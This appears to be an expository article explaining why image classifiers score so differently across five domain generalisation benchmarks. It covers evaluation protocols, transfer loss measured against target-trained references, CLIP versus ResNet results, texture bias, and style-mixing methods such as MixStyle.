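# Why accuracy on unseen image domains differs so much between PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and DomainNet

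## The five datasets and the scores to be explained

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a classifier on data from several sources so that it also works on data from a source not used in training. For images, a domain is a set of pictures collected or made in one way, such as pencil sketches or the photographs from one automatic camera in a forest. Researchers train the classifier on several source domains and test it on a different one, called the target domain. The classes stay the same. For example, a classifier trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons might be tested on sketches, with dogs, horses and houses as the classes in all four domains.

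The usual way of testing a classifier hides this problem, because the test images come from the same collection as the training images. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) gives the examples of self-driving systems that do badly in light or weather unlike that of their training data, and medical systems that fail on data from another hospital. Domain adaptation is a related but easier problem, because unlabelled target images are available during training. In domain generalisation no target data are available, so every method has to assume that something stays constant across domains, and nobody can check that assumption until target data arrive.

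### The datasets

Much of the research on unseen image domains uses the same five public datasets. For example, Cho, Kim and Kim (2025) tested a new optimiser on these five in *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization*. PACS is named after the initials of its domains (photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch), and VLCS after the four older photo collections that make it up. The sizes below are for Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's versions.

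| Dataset | Classes | Images | Domains | What changes between domains | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 7 | 9,991 | art, cartoon, photo, sketch | style of depiction | 1 in 7 (14.3%) |
| VLCS | 5 | 10,729 | Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09, VOC2007 | who collected the photographs, and how | 1 in 5 (20%) |
| OfficeHome | 65 | 15,588 | art, clipart, product, real | style of depiction and setting | 1 in 65 (1.5%) |
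| TerraIncognita | 10 | 24,788 | four camera locations: L38, L43, L46, L100 | place where an automatic wildlife camera stands | 1 in 10 (10%) |
| DomainNet | 345 | 586,575 | clipart, infograph, painting, quickdraw, real, sketch | style of depiction | 1 in 345 (0.3%) |

*Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (Lyou, Choi and colleagues, 2026) groups the benchmarks in much the same way, by what differs between domains: style in PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet, how the data were acquired in VLCS, and camera location in TerraIncognita. Only VLCS and TerraIncognita consist entirely of photographs.

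The last column is there because a score of 41% means something different on DomainNet, where guessing gives 0.3%, than it would on TerraIncognita, where guessing gives 10%. But guessing is a weak baseline. If one class makes up half of the test images, a classifier that always predicts that class scores 50%, however many classes there are.

### Ordinary training, and what can go wrong with it

The baseline for all comparisons is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is just ordinary training. The researcher pools the images of all source domains, ignores which domain each one came from, and adjusts the network until its average error on the pool is as low as possible. For $n$ pooled images $x_i$ with correct classes $y_i$, ERM looks for the classifier

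$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the network gives the correct class a lower probability. "Risk" is the name for the average loss over everything the classifier might meet, and "empirical" means that the training images stand in for that everything. They are a fair stand-in when the test images come from the same distribution, which in domain generalisation they do not. (The formula is also slightly idealised. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's code each training step takes one batch from every source domain, so a small domain has about as much influence as a large one.)

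The network $f = w \circ \phi$ has two parts. The feature extractor $\phi$ turns an image into a vector of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, and the classifier head $w$, the last layer, turns that vector into a class. As a simplified example, some numbers in the vector might go up when the image contains fur and others when it contains wheels, and the head would then give "dog" a high score for fur and a low one for wheels. A failure on the target domain could come from either part.

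A style shift is a change in how objects are depicted, such as from a photograph of a horse to a line drawing of one. A label shift is a change in how common each class is. Suppose one camera by a stream records mostly raccoons, while another in dry scrub records mostly coyotes. A raccoon may look the same at both places, but a classifier that has learned to favour "raccoon" when an image is unclear will make more mistakes at the second camera.

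A spurious feature is an image property that correlates with a class in the source domains but not reliably elsewhere. If nearly all the cows in the source photographs stand on grass, green ground predicts "cow" in those photographs, but this fails for a cow on a beach. The ERM formula does not penalize relying on such features, because it measures only the average error on the pooled images.

Many methods try to do better by learning a domain-invariant representation, meaning features whose distribution is the same in every domain. Lyou and colleagues illustrate the idea with an apple. If the extractor sends a sketch and a photograph of an apple to the same region of the vector space, and does the same for every other class, then an image's domain can no longer be inferred from its vector, and a head that works for photographs should also work for sketches.

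### How the test works

The standard procedure is to leave one domain out at a time:

1. Start from a network that has already learned to classify some large image collection. In the 2020 study this was ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, pretrained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. Replace its last layer with a new one for the classes of the dataset at hand.
2. Pick one domain as the target and set it aside.
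3. Train the network on all the other domains, keeping back 20% of the images of each for validation.
4. Measure the accuracy on the target domain.
5. Repeat with every domain as the target in turn, and average the accuracies, each domain counting equally.

On PACS this means four rounds of training. In the 2020 study, ERM reached 88.1% on art, 77.9% on cartoons, 97.8% on photographs and 79.1% on sketches. The PACS score is the mean of these, 85.7%. Accuracy can therefore vary widely between the domains that a dataset's score averages.

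During training, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also randomly crop and flip the source images, shift their colours and turn one in ten grey. They think of this as removing features. A network that trains on randomly recoloured images can rely less on colour, so its accuracy on the target domain should rise if colour happens to be what differs between the domains. Whether it rises is partly luck, because the people who design the alterations are not allowed to look at the target domain.

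The procedure has barely changed since. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses the same leave-one-out rounds, still holds out 20% of each source domain for validation, and uses no target images for any decision.

That last condition is harder to keep than it looks. Someone has to choose the network's hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate or the batch size) and decide when to stop training. The natural way to choose is to try several values and keep the one that does best on held-back images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare three options for which domain those images come from.

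Source validation pools the held-back 20% of every source domain and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on that pool. It takes little compute and uses no target data, but it assumes that the target resembles the sources, which is in doubt.

Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation imitates the real test by holding out each source domain in turn. With sketches as the target in PACS, one would train on photographs and art and check on cartoons, then repeat this holding out photographs, and again holding out art. One would then retrain on all three domains using the settings with the best average accuracy. This method assumes that the source domains and the target are like draws from one larger population of domains. For ERM, it gave slightly lower scores than source validation on all five datasets (83.3% against 85.7% on PACS, for example).

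The remaining option is to choose settings using labelled images from the target domain itself, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call oracle selection. They report such results but do not accept them as a valid benchmark, because the problem assumes those images are unavailable, and anyone with unlimited access to them could simply train on them. Even when they allowed only one evaluation on the target for each of 20 hyperparameter settings, with no choice of stopping point, ERM's score on TerraIncognita rose from 47.2% to 52.7%. On PACS it rose to 87.1%, and on the other three datasets it moved by 0.4 points up or down. So a new method that reported 52% on TerraIncognita after choosing its settings on the target would look five points better than ERM with source validation, but might be no better.

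How best to use source data to choose among saved versions of a network is still an open question. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) compares the usual rule, which picks the version with the highest source-validation accuracy, with other rules across 540 training runs on PACS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita, with 51 saved versions from each run.

### The scores of 2020

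Before 2020, papers on domain generalisation used different networks, training data and ways of choosing hyperparameters, and some did not report how they chose them. This made it hard to know whether a higher score reflected a better method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common testbed, DomainBed, with nine algorithms and seven datasets: the five above and two artificial ones made from handwritten digits. They drew 20 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and target domain, and ran the whole study three times with new random choices throughout, training 45,900 networks in total.

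ERM, with source validation, scored:

- 85.7% on PACS
- 77.4% on VLCS
- 67.5% on OfficeHome
- 47.2% on TerraIncognita
- 41.2% on DomainNet

These figures are from the paper's first arXiv version (July 2020). Other papers report slightly different figures for nominally the same baseline. For example, *PatchGen* (Tan, Yu and Yang, 2026) lists ERM with a ResNet-50 at 84.2%, 77.3%, 67.6%, 47.8% and 44.0%, with the datasets in the same order. The ranking does not change, and the standard errors in the 2020 study were half a point or less, so the differences between datasets are far too large to be noise.

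At the time, the study drew attention because none of the eight specialised algorithms improved on ERM's overall average by more than a point. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) says DomainBed revealed that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz were more cautious. They attributed their baseline's strength to a larger network, stronger random alteration of the images and careful tuning, and acknowledged that some older methods might also improve with the same changes.

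The five scores look different when compared with random guessing. ERM was right about 140 times as often as a random guess on DomainNet, and not quite five times as often on TerraIncognita. Neither raw accuracy nor this ratio is the one correct measure, so the list above is not a ranking of how badly the network coped with each change of domain.

### The scores of 2026

Most of the leading results now start from a different kind of pretrained network. OpenAI trained CLIP on some 400 million images from the web and their captions. Its image encoder and text encoder place pictures and phrases in the same vector space, so it can classify images without further training. To do this, one encodes a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each class and picks the phrase closest to the image. This is called zero-shot classification, and it uses no source domains.

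*SHED* (Gan and Wei, 2026) compares zero-shot CLIP, ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP (ERM) and its own method, also called SHED. The method subtracts each source domain's average image vector from every image vector in that domain, on the theory that the average represents the style and the remainder represents the class. It does a similar subtraction for text, then trains the image encoder to bring the image and text remainders closer together. All three rows for 2026 use the same CLIP model, ViT-B/16. The top row repeats the 2020 scores.

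| | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, ResNet-50 (2020) | 85.7 | 77.4 | 67.5 | 47.2 | 41.2 |
| CLIP, zero-shot (2026) | 96.2 | 81.7 | 82.0 | 33.4 | 57.5 |
| CLIP, ERM (2026) | 96.1 | 83.0 | 83.3 | 60.9 | 59.9 |
| CLIP, SHED (2026) | 97.6 | 85.4 | 87.7 | 62.5 | 63.9 |

All the fine-tuned scores are well above those of 2020, and on every dataset the gain from replacing the old network with CLIP is larger than the gain from replacing ERM with SHED. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) gives one reason for caution about that rise: CLIP's web-scale training data may already have covered many of the supposedly unseen domains.

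The lowest-scoring dataset has also changed, from DomainNet in 2020 to TerraIncognita with zero-shot CLIP. TerraIncognita is lowest by 24 points, and it is the only dataset on which zero-shot CLIP does worse than the ResNet-50 of 2020. Fine-tuning on other camera locations closes most of TerraIncognita's gap to the other datasets. With SHED, it is lowest by only 1.4 points, and with plain ERM, DomainNet scores a point below it. Lyou and colleagues train the image encoder towards fixed text vectors for the class names and reach much higher scores with the same CLIP model, but the same two datasets come last, with TerraIncognita at 75.1% and DomainNet at 75.8%.

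Other kinds of pretraining give yet another order. Tan and colleagues used DINOv2, a network pretrained on images without labels or captions. Their method scored 65.8% on TerraIncognita and 56.0% on DomainNet, which puts DomainNet clearly last again. When they fine-tuned a network pretrained to fill in hidden patches of images, accuracy on PACS fell to 70.1%, below the 78.5% on VLCS. The ranking therefore depends on the network as well as the datasets.

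Still, the 2020 study used the same pretrained network, training procedure and rule for choosing settings on every dataset, and ERM scored 44.5 points higher on PACS than on DomainNet. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz asked whether a network trained on photographs should be expected to classify cartoons, and how anyone could establish the best possible accuracy on an unseen domain. A network might do badly on DomainNet because doodles look so unlike photographs, or because 345 classes are hard to tell apart in any style.

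## How much of each shortfall comes from the change of domain

Training a second model with data from the target domain included helps to tell these two explanations apart. Suppose a network trained on photographs, paintings and clipart classifies 50% of sketches correctly. If adding labelled sketches to the training data raises accuracy to 95%, most of the original mistakes came from the lack of sketches in training. If accuracy rises only to 55%, the sketches are hard for the network even after training on sketches, and a perfect remedy for the change of domain would gain only about five points.

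The second model's accuracy on the target domain is the target-trained reference. Write $R$ for this reference and $A$ for the accuracy of the model that never saw the target domain, both in per cent. The distance from a perfect score then splits into two parts:

$$100 - A = (R - A) + (100 - R).$$

The transfer loss, $R - A$, is the accuracy the model loses by not having trained on the target domain. The rest of the shortfall, $100 - R$, is the error that remains even when the model has trained on that domain.

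Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, measured both $A$ and $R$ on all five datasets by fine-tuning the same pretrained network. They used OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP with the same ViT-B/16 design, pretrained on a public collection of 400 million captioned web images. For $A$, they trained with ERM in the usual leave-one-out rounds, with default rather than tuned hyperparameters. For $R$, they trained on 80% of the images from every domain, including the target, and tested on the other 20%.

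| | ERM, target unseen | Target-trained reference | Transfer loss | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.2 | 97.2 | 12.0 | 2.8 |
| VLCS | 77.9 | 87.9 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| OfficeHome | 75.0 | 86.2 | 11.2 | 13.8 |
| TerraIncognita | 39.0 | 92.4 | 53.4 | 7.6 |
| DomainNet | 50.5 | 70.4 | 19.9 | 29.6 |

DomainNet and TerraIncognita have the lowest ERM scores, as they did in 2020, but for nearly opposite reasons. On TerraIncognita, seven eighths of the shortfall is transfer loss. A network trained on images from the target camera gets 92.4% right, so the animals are not especially hard to recognise. On DomainNet, 60% of the shortfall remains after training on the target domain. Eliminating transfer loss on all five datasets would raise DomainNet's score by 20 points, to 70.4%, which would then be the lowest of the five.

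The same arithmetic applies to the differences between datasets. ERM scored 34.7 points higher on PACS than on DomainNet. The reference accuracies for the two datasets differ by 26.8 points, so about three quarters of that gap does not come from the change of domain. ERM scored 46.2 points higher on PACS than on TerraIncognita, and the difference in reference accuracy accounts for only 4.8 of those points.

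VLCS and OfficeHome lie in between, with slightly more remainder than transfer loss. PACS has a transfer loss about as large as theirs, and its higher score comes from having almost no remainder. In other words, ERM did not cope better with a new drawing style in PACS than with a new photo collection in VLCS. (The remainder is not purely difficulty, since some images carry the wrong label and a model that recognises the object correctly still loses the point.)

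### The same subtraction with stronger methods

A better training method than ERM might reduce the transfer loss. The best single method that Teterwak and colleagues tested was CLIPood, which fine-tunes CLIP while keeping it close to the pretrained model. It averages the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones and adds a loss term that uses CLIP's text encoder to limit changes in the network's outputs. CLIPood scored 96.8% on PACS, 83.4% on VLCS, 88.3% on OfficeHome, 58.5% on TerraIncognita and 63.6% on DomainNet.

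The table below gives the transfer loss for CLIPood and three comparisons, all measured against the references above. Zero-shot is OpenCLIP without fine-tuning. MIRO + MPA combines two older methods. MIRO keeps the image features close to CLIP's, and MPA averages the network's weights over the later part of training.

| | Zero-shot | ERM | MIRO + MPA | CLIPood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.2 | 12.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
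| VLCS | 5.5 | 10.0 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| OfficeHome | 0.8 | 11.2 | −1.7 | −2.1 |
| TerraIncognita | 59.2 | 53.4 | 34.2 | 33.9 |
| DomainNet | 10.9 | 19.9 | 8.0 | 6.8 |

With CLIPood, the loss nearly disappears on PACS and becomes negative on OfficeHome. It falls by about half on VLCS and by two thirds on DomainNet. On TerraIncognita it falls by 19.5 points, more than on any other dataset, but a loss of 33.9 points remains. MIRO + MPA gives almost the same results on all five datasets, so the pattern does not seem to be specific to CLIPood.

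Before any fine-tuning, OpenCLIP was within 0.2 points of the reference on PACS (zero-shot column). After ERM fine-tuning on three of the four styles, its accuracy on the fourth was 11.8 points lower. Much the same happened on OfficeHome. These losses depend on the change of domain, in that the same network does well when the target images are in the training set. But the network could already handle the new domain, and careless fine-tuning reduced its accuracy there. TerraIncognita is the only one of the five datasets on which ERM improved on zero-shot classification, by 5.8 points.

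CLIPood's gain over ERM on TerraIncognita was also uneven. It was 39 points at camera location L100 (74.3% against 35.3%) and between 11 and 17 points at the other three locations. Teterwak and colleagues give the target-trained model's average accuracy, 92.4%, but not its accuracy at each location. To reach that average, the model must have scored at least 69.6% at every location, since it could score no more than 100% at the other three. CLIPood scored 47.4% at L46, so its transfer loss there is at least 22 points.

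The target-trained model's accuracy on each DomainNet domain is not available, so the loss cannot be divided among the domains. CLIPood scored 85.9% on "real", the domain of photographs, and 21.2% on quickdraw, the domain of doodles. Its average over the six domains was 6.8 points below the target-trained model's, which is a total of 40.8 points. If the target-trained model got 62% of the doodles right and only matched CLIPood elsewhere, quickdraw would account for the entire loss. If it got 25% right, the doodles would be hard even for a model trained on them, and most of the loss would lie in other domains. The conclusion that DomainNet is mostly a hard task therefore applies to the average and could be wrong for quickdraw.

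### How far to trust the reference

The reference model that Teterwak and colleagues label an upper bound is not a strict one. On OfficeHome, CLIPood beats it by 2.1 points without training on the target domain, and three of the other methods and combinations they tested also beat it. This is probably because the reference model is trained on target images but without CLIPood's protection against losing what CLIP learned in pretraining. Combining target images with a good training method would presumably give higher accuracy than either alone.

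In 2026, Lyou and colleagues reached 75.8% on DomainNet without target images, more than five points above the reference of 70.4%. The comparison is loose because the pretrained weights and training recipe both differ. Still, it means that the remainder of 29.6 points reflects how hard DomainNet was for one network with one recipe, rather than a fixed property of the dataset. On TerraIncognita, the same method reached 75.1%, which is still 17 points below the reference, so the loss there remains large even with a much better method.

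The two accuracies are also measured on slightly different images. The reference is tested on a random fifth of each domain's images, and the other methods are tested on the whole target domain. This should matter little for most of the datasets, but it may inflate the reference accuracy on TerraIncognita, because a camera can take several nearly identical frames of one animal, and a random split can put some in the training set and others in the test set.

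Training on the target domain teaches a model how common each class is there, as well as what the images look like, so the transfer loss includes any accuracy lost to label shift. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, describe the label shift between TerraIncognita's domains as serious and chose a different dataset for their own experiments partly for that reason. The subtraction cannot show how much of the 53.4 points comes from unfamiliar scenery and how much from unfamiliar class frequencies.

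Galstyan and colleagues proposed a finer subtraction that splits the error on unseen domains into four successive differences. They start from the error on the source domains, and they warn that a term can be negative when the target images are easier than the source images. On PACS, for example, ERM in the 2020 study classified 97.8% of photographs correctly after training on art, cartoons and sketches, which are harder. Compared with accuracy on those sources, this might well have looked like a gain. Comparing with a model trained on the target domain avoids this problem, because both accuracies are measured on the same domain. The loss can still be negative when the two models were trained differently, as on OfficeHome.

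The recipe matters a good deal even when the method has the same name. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unified and Effective Domain Generalization*, list ERM with a CLIP ViT-B/16 at 93.7% on PACS and 52.3% on TerraIncognita. Gan and Wei's figures for nominally the same thing are 96.1% and 60.9%. Each recipe ought to have its own reference, which neither paper gives. As a rough check, one can subtract their ERM scores from Teterwak and colleagues' references anyway:

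| ERM scores from | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teterwak and colleagues | 12.0 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 53.4 | 19.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3.5 | 5.2 | 7.7 | 40.1 | 16.6 |
| Gan and Wei | 1.1 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 31.5 | 10.5 |

TerraIncognita ranks first and DomainNet second in every row, but the order of PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome varies, so little can be concluded from it.

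The exact size of TerraIncognita's loss is also uncertain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) leaves the dataset off its leaderboards because most results on it fluctuate so much. The noise within a single study can be modest. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* gives ERM an uncertainty of 0.8 points on TerraIncognita, compared with 0.2 on DomainNet. Studies disagree with each other by far more, about 22 points in the table above. Even so, the smallest of the three estimates for TerraIncognita is three times the DomainNet figure in the same row.

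Changing the network can move the scores even more. With ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, Zhang and colleagues' ERM scored 85.9% on OfficeHome when trained without target images, close to the CLIP reference of 86.2%. ConvNeXt-B could still have a transfer loss, because the loss is the gap to its own target-trained reference, which could be well above 86.2%.

### Points or relative error

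The losses so far are in percentage points, which can be added up to show where the missing accuracy went. Someone deploying a classifier might prefer to know how many times as often it fails in a new domain. ERM made 8.0 times as many errors as the reference on TerraIncognita, 5.3 times as many on PACS, 1.8 times as many on both VLCS and OfficeHome, and 1.7 times as many on DomainNet. Ranked by this ratio, DomainNet drops from second to last and PACS rises to second.

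Both measures are valid, but when the reference accuracy is close to 100%, a small change in it can change the ratio a lot. If the reference on PACS were 98.2% instead of 97.2%, the ratio would rise from 5.3 to 8.2, above TerraIncognita's, while the loss would grow by only one point. With CLIPood, the ratio is 1.1 on PACS but still 5.5 on TerraIncognita. TerraIncognita therefore has the largest transfer loss on either measure and with either method.

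### Evidence from a ResNet-50

All of these references come from one CLIP network, while the 2020 scores came from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, ran a similar comparison with a ResNet-50 on PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and DomainNet. They trained one network by ERM on the source domains and another on all domains, including the target, then tested both on target images held out from training. They call training on target images "cheating" and treat the result as the ideal case with no domain shift.

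Training only the classifier head on target images raised accuracy by roughly 10 to 15%. Training the whole network on them usually added little more, though on a few domains it added about another 5%. This gain is close to the 10 to 20 points that ERM lost on the same four datasets in Teterwak and colleagues' experiment, so transfer losses of roughly this size do not seem peculiar to CLIP. Rosenfeld and colleagues also say the network trained on all domains "still leaves a bit to be desired", and they treat its errors as a separate problem of learning several domains at once.

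Their experiment does not settle the order of the datasets, because they plot the target-trained accuracies as bars without printing the values and did not include TerraIncognita. The claim that TerraIncognita is mostly a hard transfer for a ResNet-50 is therefore inferred from the CLIP result. The inference is fairly safe. ERM with a ResNet-50 scored 47.2% on TerraIncognita in 2020, so a target-trained ResNet-50 would have to score below about 74% for the rest of the shortfall to exceed the transfer loss. For DomainNet the threshold is about 71%, almost exactly what the CLIP network reached with target images. If a ResNet-50 only matched CLIP, DomainNet's shortfall would split roughly in half, and DomainNet would be "mostly a hard task" only if the ResNet-50 scored lower than CLIP.

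## PACS and the change from photographs to drawings

PACS had the highest accuracy of the five datasets in 2020, although Li, Yang and colleagues had built it to be hard. In *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (2017), they objected that existing tests, including VLCS, contained only photographs. The domains in those tests differed in the type of camera or in who had collected the pictures, and networks pretrained on ImageNet already handled much of that difference. They also thought photographs were a weak reason for doing the research, because anyone who needs a classifier for a new kind of photograph can usually collect enough examples to train one, whereas there may not be enough sketches, or paintings in a given style, to collect. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz later took nearly the opposite view of cartoons, which they thought would be easiest to classify by collecting and labeling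 a small set.

Li and colleagues built PACS from the classes that four sources had in common: Caltech256 (photographs), Sketchy (photographs and sketches), TU-Berlin (sketches) and Google Images (paintings, cartoons and more photographs). The seven shared classes are dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. *Fuse and Attend* (2022) lists 1,670 photographs, 2,048 paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches. Because the PACS score weights the four domains equally, one photograph counts more than twice as much as one sketch.

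Li and colleagues then compared training within a domain with training on the other three, using AlexNet, an older and smaller convolutional network. Accuracy was on average 20.2 points lower when they trained on the other domains, against 10.0 points on VLCS. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 67.1% on PACS and 72.0% on VLCS, so in 2017 PACS was the harder test, as intended. Adding back the lost points gives within-domain accuracies of roughly 87% for PACS and 82% for VLCS, so even for AlexNet the seven PACS classes were easier to tell apart. PACS scored lower only because the change of style reduced accuracy so much, and it overtook VLCS once better networks had made that loss smaller.

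### Accuracy by target domain

The table below shows PACS results for four networks. The ResNet-18 row comes from *Domain Generalization with MixStyle* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021), and the CLIP row comes from *Simulate, Refocus and Ensemble* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025). The first three networks were pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the three source domains, while CLIP was not fine-tuned.

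| | Photo | Art | Cartoon | Sketch | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ERM (2017) | 87.7 | 63.3 | 63.1 | 54.1 | 67.1 |
| ResNet-18, ERM (2021) | 96.0 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 69.2 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50, ERM (2020) | 97.8 | 88.1 | 78.0 | 79.1 | 85.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, zero-shot (2025) | 99.9 | 97.1 | 99.1 | 88.1 | 96.1 |

Accuracy is highest on photographs in every row. *A Fourier-based Framework for Domain Generalization* (2021) attributes this to their similarity to ImageNet, which seems the best explanation. The network has already trained on more than a million ImageNet photographs, so the photo domain is not really unseen, even though the three source domains contain no photographs.

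Sketches are at the other extreme, with dark lines on a white background and none of the colour, shading or surface patterns of a photograph. Paintings keep all of these to some degree. With ResNet-50, cartoons scored a point lower than sketches, which is too small a difference to explain. Cartoons have colour, but usually in flat areas, and they often exaggerate an animal's proportions, so both surface and outline can differ from those in a photograph. The amount of training data may also matter, since only 6,062 source images remain when sketches are the target, compared with 8,321 when photographs are.

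### Texture and shape

The usual explanation for the low sketch scores is that networks trained on photographs rely on texture, a pattern that repeats over a surface, such as fur or brickwork. Nearly every photograph of an elephant shows its skin, and a small patch is enough to recognise the animal. To use the outline, a network has to combine information from distant parts of the image, and there is little pressure to learn this when skin is enough to classify the training images. The network then does poorly on sketches, which show the elephant's outline but not its skin texture.

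Small patches of an ImageNet image are often enough to classify it. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested BagNets, which are versions of ResNet-50 that cannot relate distant parts of an image to each other. A BagNet using patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of images, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

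The main experiment tested whether people and networks classify objects by texture or by shape. It started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, from 16 everyday categories such as cat, bottle and truck, and kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly. Style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture with the surface appearance of another, was then used to make 1,280 "cue-conflict" images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of the 16 categories. The networks classified the same images.

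Geirhos and colleagues counted only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People chose the shape in 95.9% of these cases and ResNet-50 in 22.1%. The other networks ranged from 17.2% (VGG-16) to 42.9% (AlexNet). Geirhos and colleagues had also tried silhouettes and edge drawings, on which the networks did much worse than people. They built the conflicting images because silhouettes and edge drawings differ from photographs in many ways at once.

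The preference for texture depends on the training data. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 on ImageNet with every picture repainted in the style of a randomly chosen painting, the share of shape answers rose to 81%.

Later work has weakened the claim about texture considerably. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture pictures also carried colour and pieces of outline, and that style transfer changed the background as well as the object. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the point about backgrounds, since removing texture from only the background raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training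 on stylised images did.

Burgert and colleagues therefore degraded one cue at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy a classifier kept:

| | Texture smoothed | Cut into 3 × 3 tiles and shuffled | Cut into 6 × 6 tiles and shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP (ViT) | 95% | 96% | 76% |

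They conclude that the basic ResNet-50 relies mostly on local shape, such as the contour of an ear or a wheel, which the finer shuffling destroys. But the comparison is somewhat uneven, because by their own measures the smoothing left about half of the texture in place, while the finer shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. Smoothing also preserves a photograph's colours and shading, so the 80% is not an estimate of accuracy on sketches.

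Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise the shape score because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When they let ImageNet-trained convolutional networks answer with any ImageNet class, instead of only the categories in the experiment, the networks identified the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. In most images they recognised neither, so "22% shape" describes a preference among the minority of images in which the network recognised either. Even so, these networks depend more than people do on small-scale detail, and drawings change much of that detail.

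### Training on altered styles

If texture and colour mislead the network, one remedy is to vary them during training while keeping the class label the same. In each round of training, Somavarapu, Ma and Kira (2020) replaced about one source image in ten with a version in the style of a painting or of an image from another source domain (*Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization*).

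Zhou and colleagues' method, MixStyle, has the same aim but creates no new pictures. It uses the fact that the early layers of a convolutional network store much of an image's style in simple statistics. Such a layer outputs a stack of grids, called channels, each of which records how strongly some local pattern appears at every position. For one channel $x$ of height $H$ and width $W$, the mean and standard deviation are

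$$\mu = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w} x_{h,w}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\left(x_{h,w}-\mu\right)^2}.$$

These two numbers give the overall level and contrast of the pattern, and say nothing about where it appears. MixStyle changes them as follows:

1. Pair the image with a second one from a different source domain, and compute that image's statistics $\tilde\mu$ and $\tilde\sigma$ for the same channel.
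2. Subtract $\mu$ from the first image's channel and divide by $\sigma$, which removes its own level and contrast.
3. Draw a random weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, from a distribution that mostly gives values close to one end or the other.
4. Put back a mixture of the two sets of statistics:

$$x' = \big(\lambda\sigma + (1-\lambda)\tilde\sigma\big)\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \lambda\mu + (1-\lambda)\tilde\mu.$$

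5. Pass $x'$ on to the next layer and train with the first image's label.

This way, a photograph of a horse might take on the statistics of a cartoon house while keeping the same arrangement of legs, neck and head. A channel's level and contrast then no longer reliably predict the class, so relying on them helps the network less. Zhou and colleagues apply the step with probability 0.5 during training and never at test time.

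The effect of mixing depends on where in the network it happens. A ResNet has four successive blocks of layers. In the version that pairs images without regard to domain, mixing after the first three blocks raised the average on PACS from 79.5% to 82.8%, but also mixing after the fourth lowered it to 75.6%, below ordinary training. Features from the last block group by class more than by domain, so mixing their statistics probably destroys information about the class.

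The Fourier-based framework reaches a similar end by another route. It splits an image into waves and trains the network to rely on their positions (the phase), which preserve outlines well, rather than on their strengths. The gains over ordinary training, in points, were:

| | Photo | Art | Cartoon | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixStyle, pairing across domains | +0.1 | +7.1 | +2.9 | +6.7 |
| Fourier-based framework | slight loss | +7.5 | +3.5 | +11.4 |

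Both methods help most on paintings and sketches and do not improve accuracy on photographs, where there was little to gain. Generic ways of making training harder do not have this effect. Mixup, which blends the pixels of two images, averaged 78.5% in Zhou and colleagues' tests, a point below ordinary training. The benefit also seems to depend on the dataset. In *MixStyle Neural Networks for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* (2021), MixStyle beat Mixup by about 4 points on PACS but by only 1 on OfficeHome.

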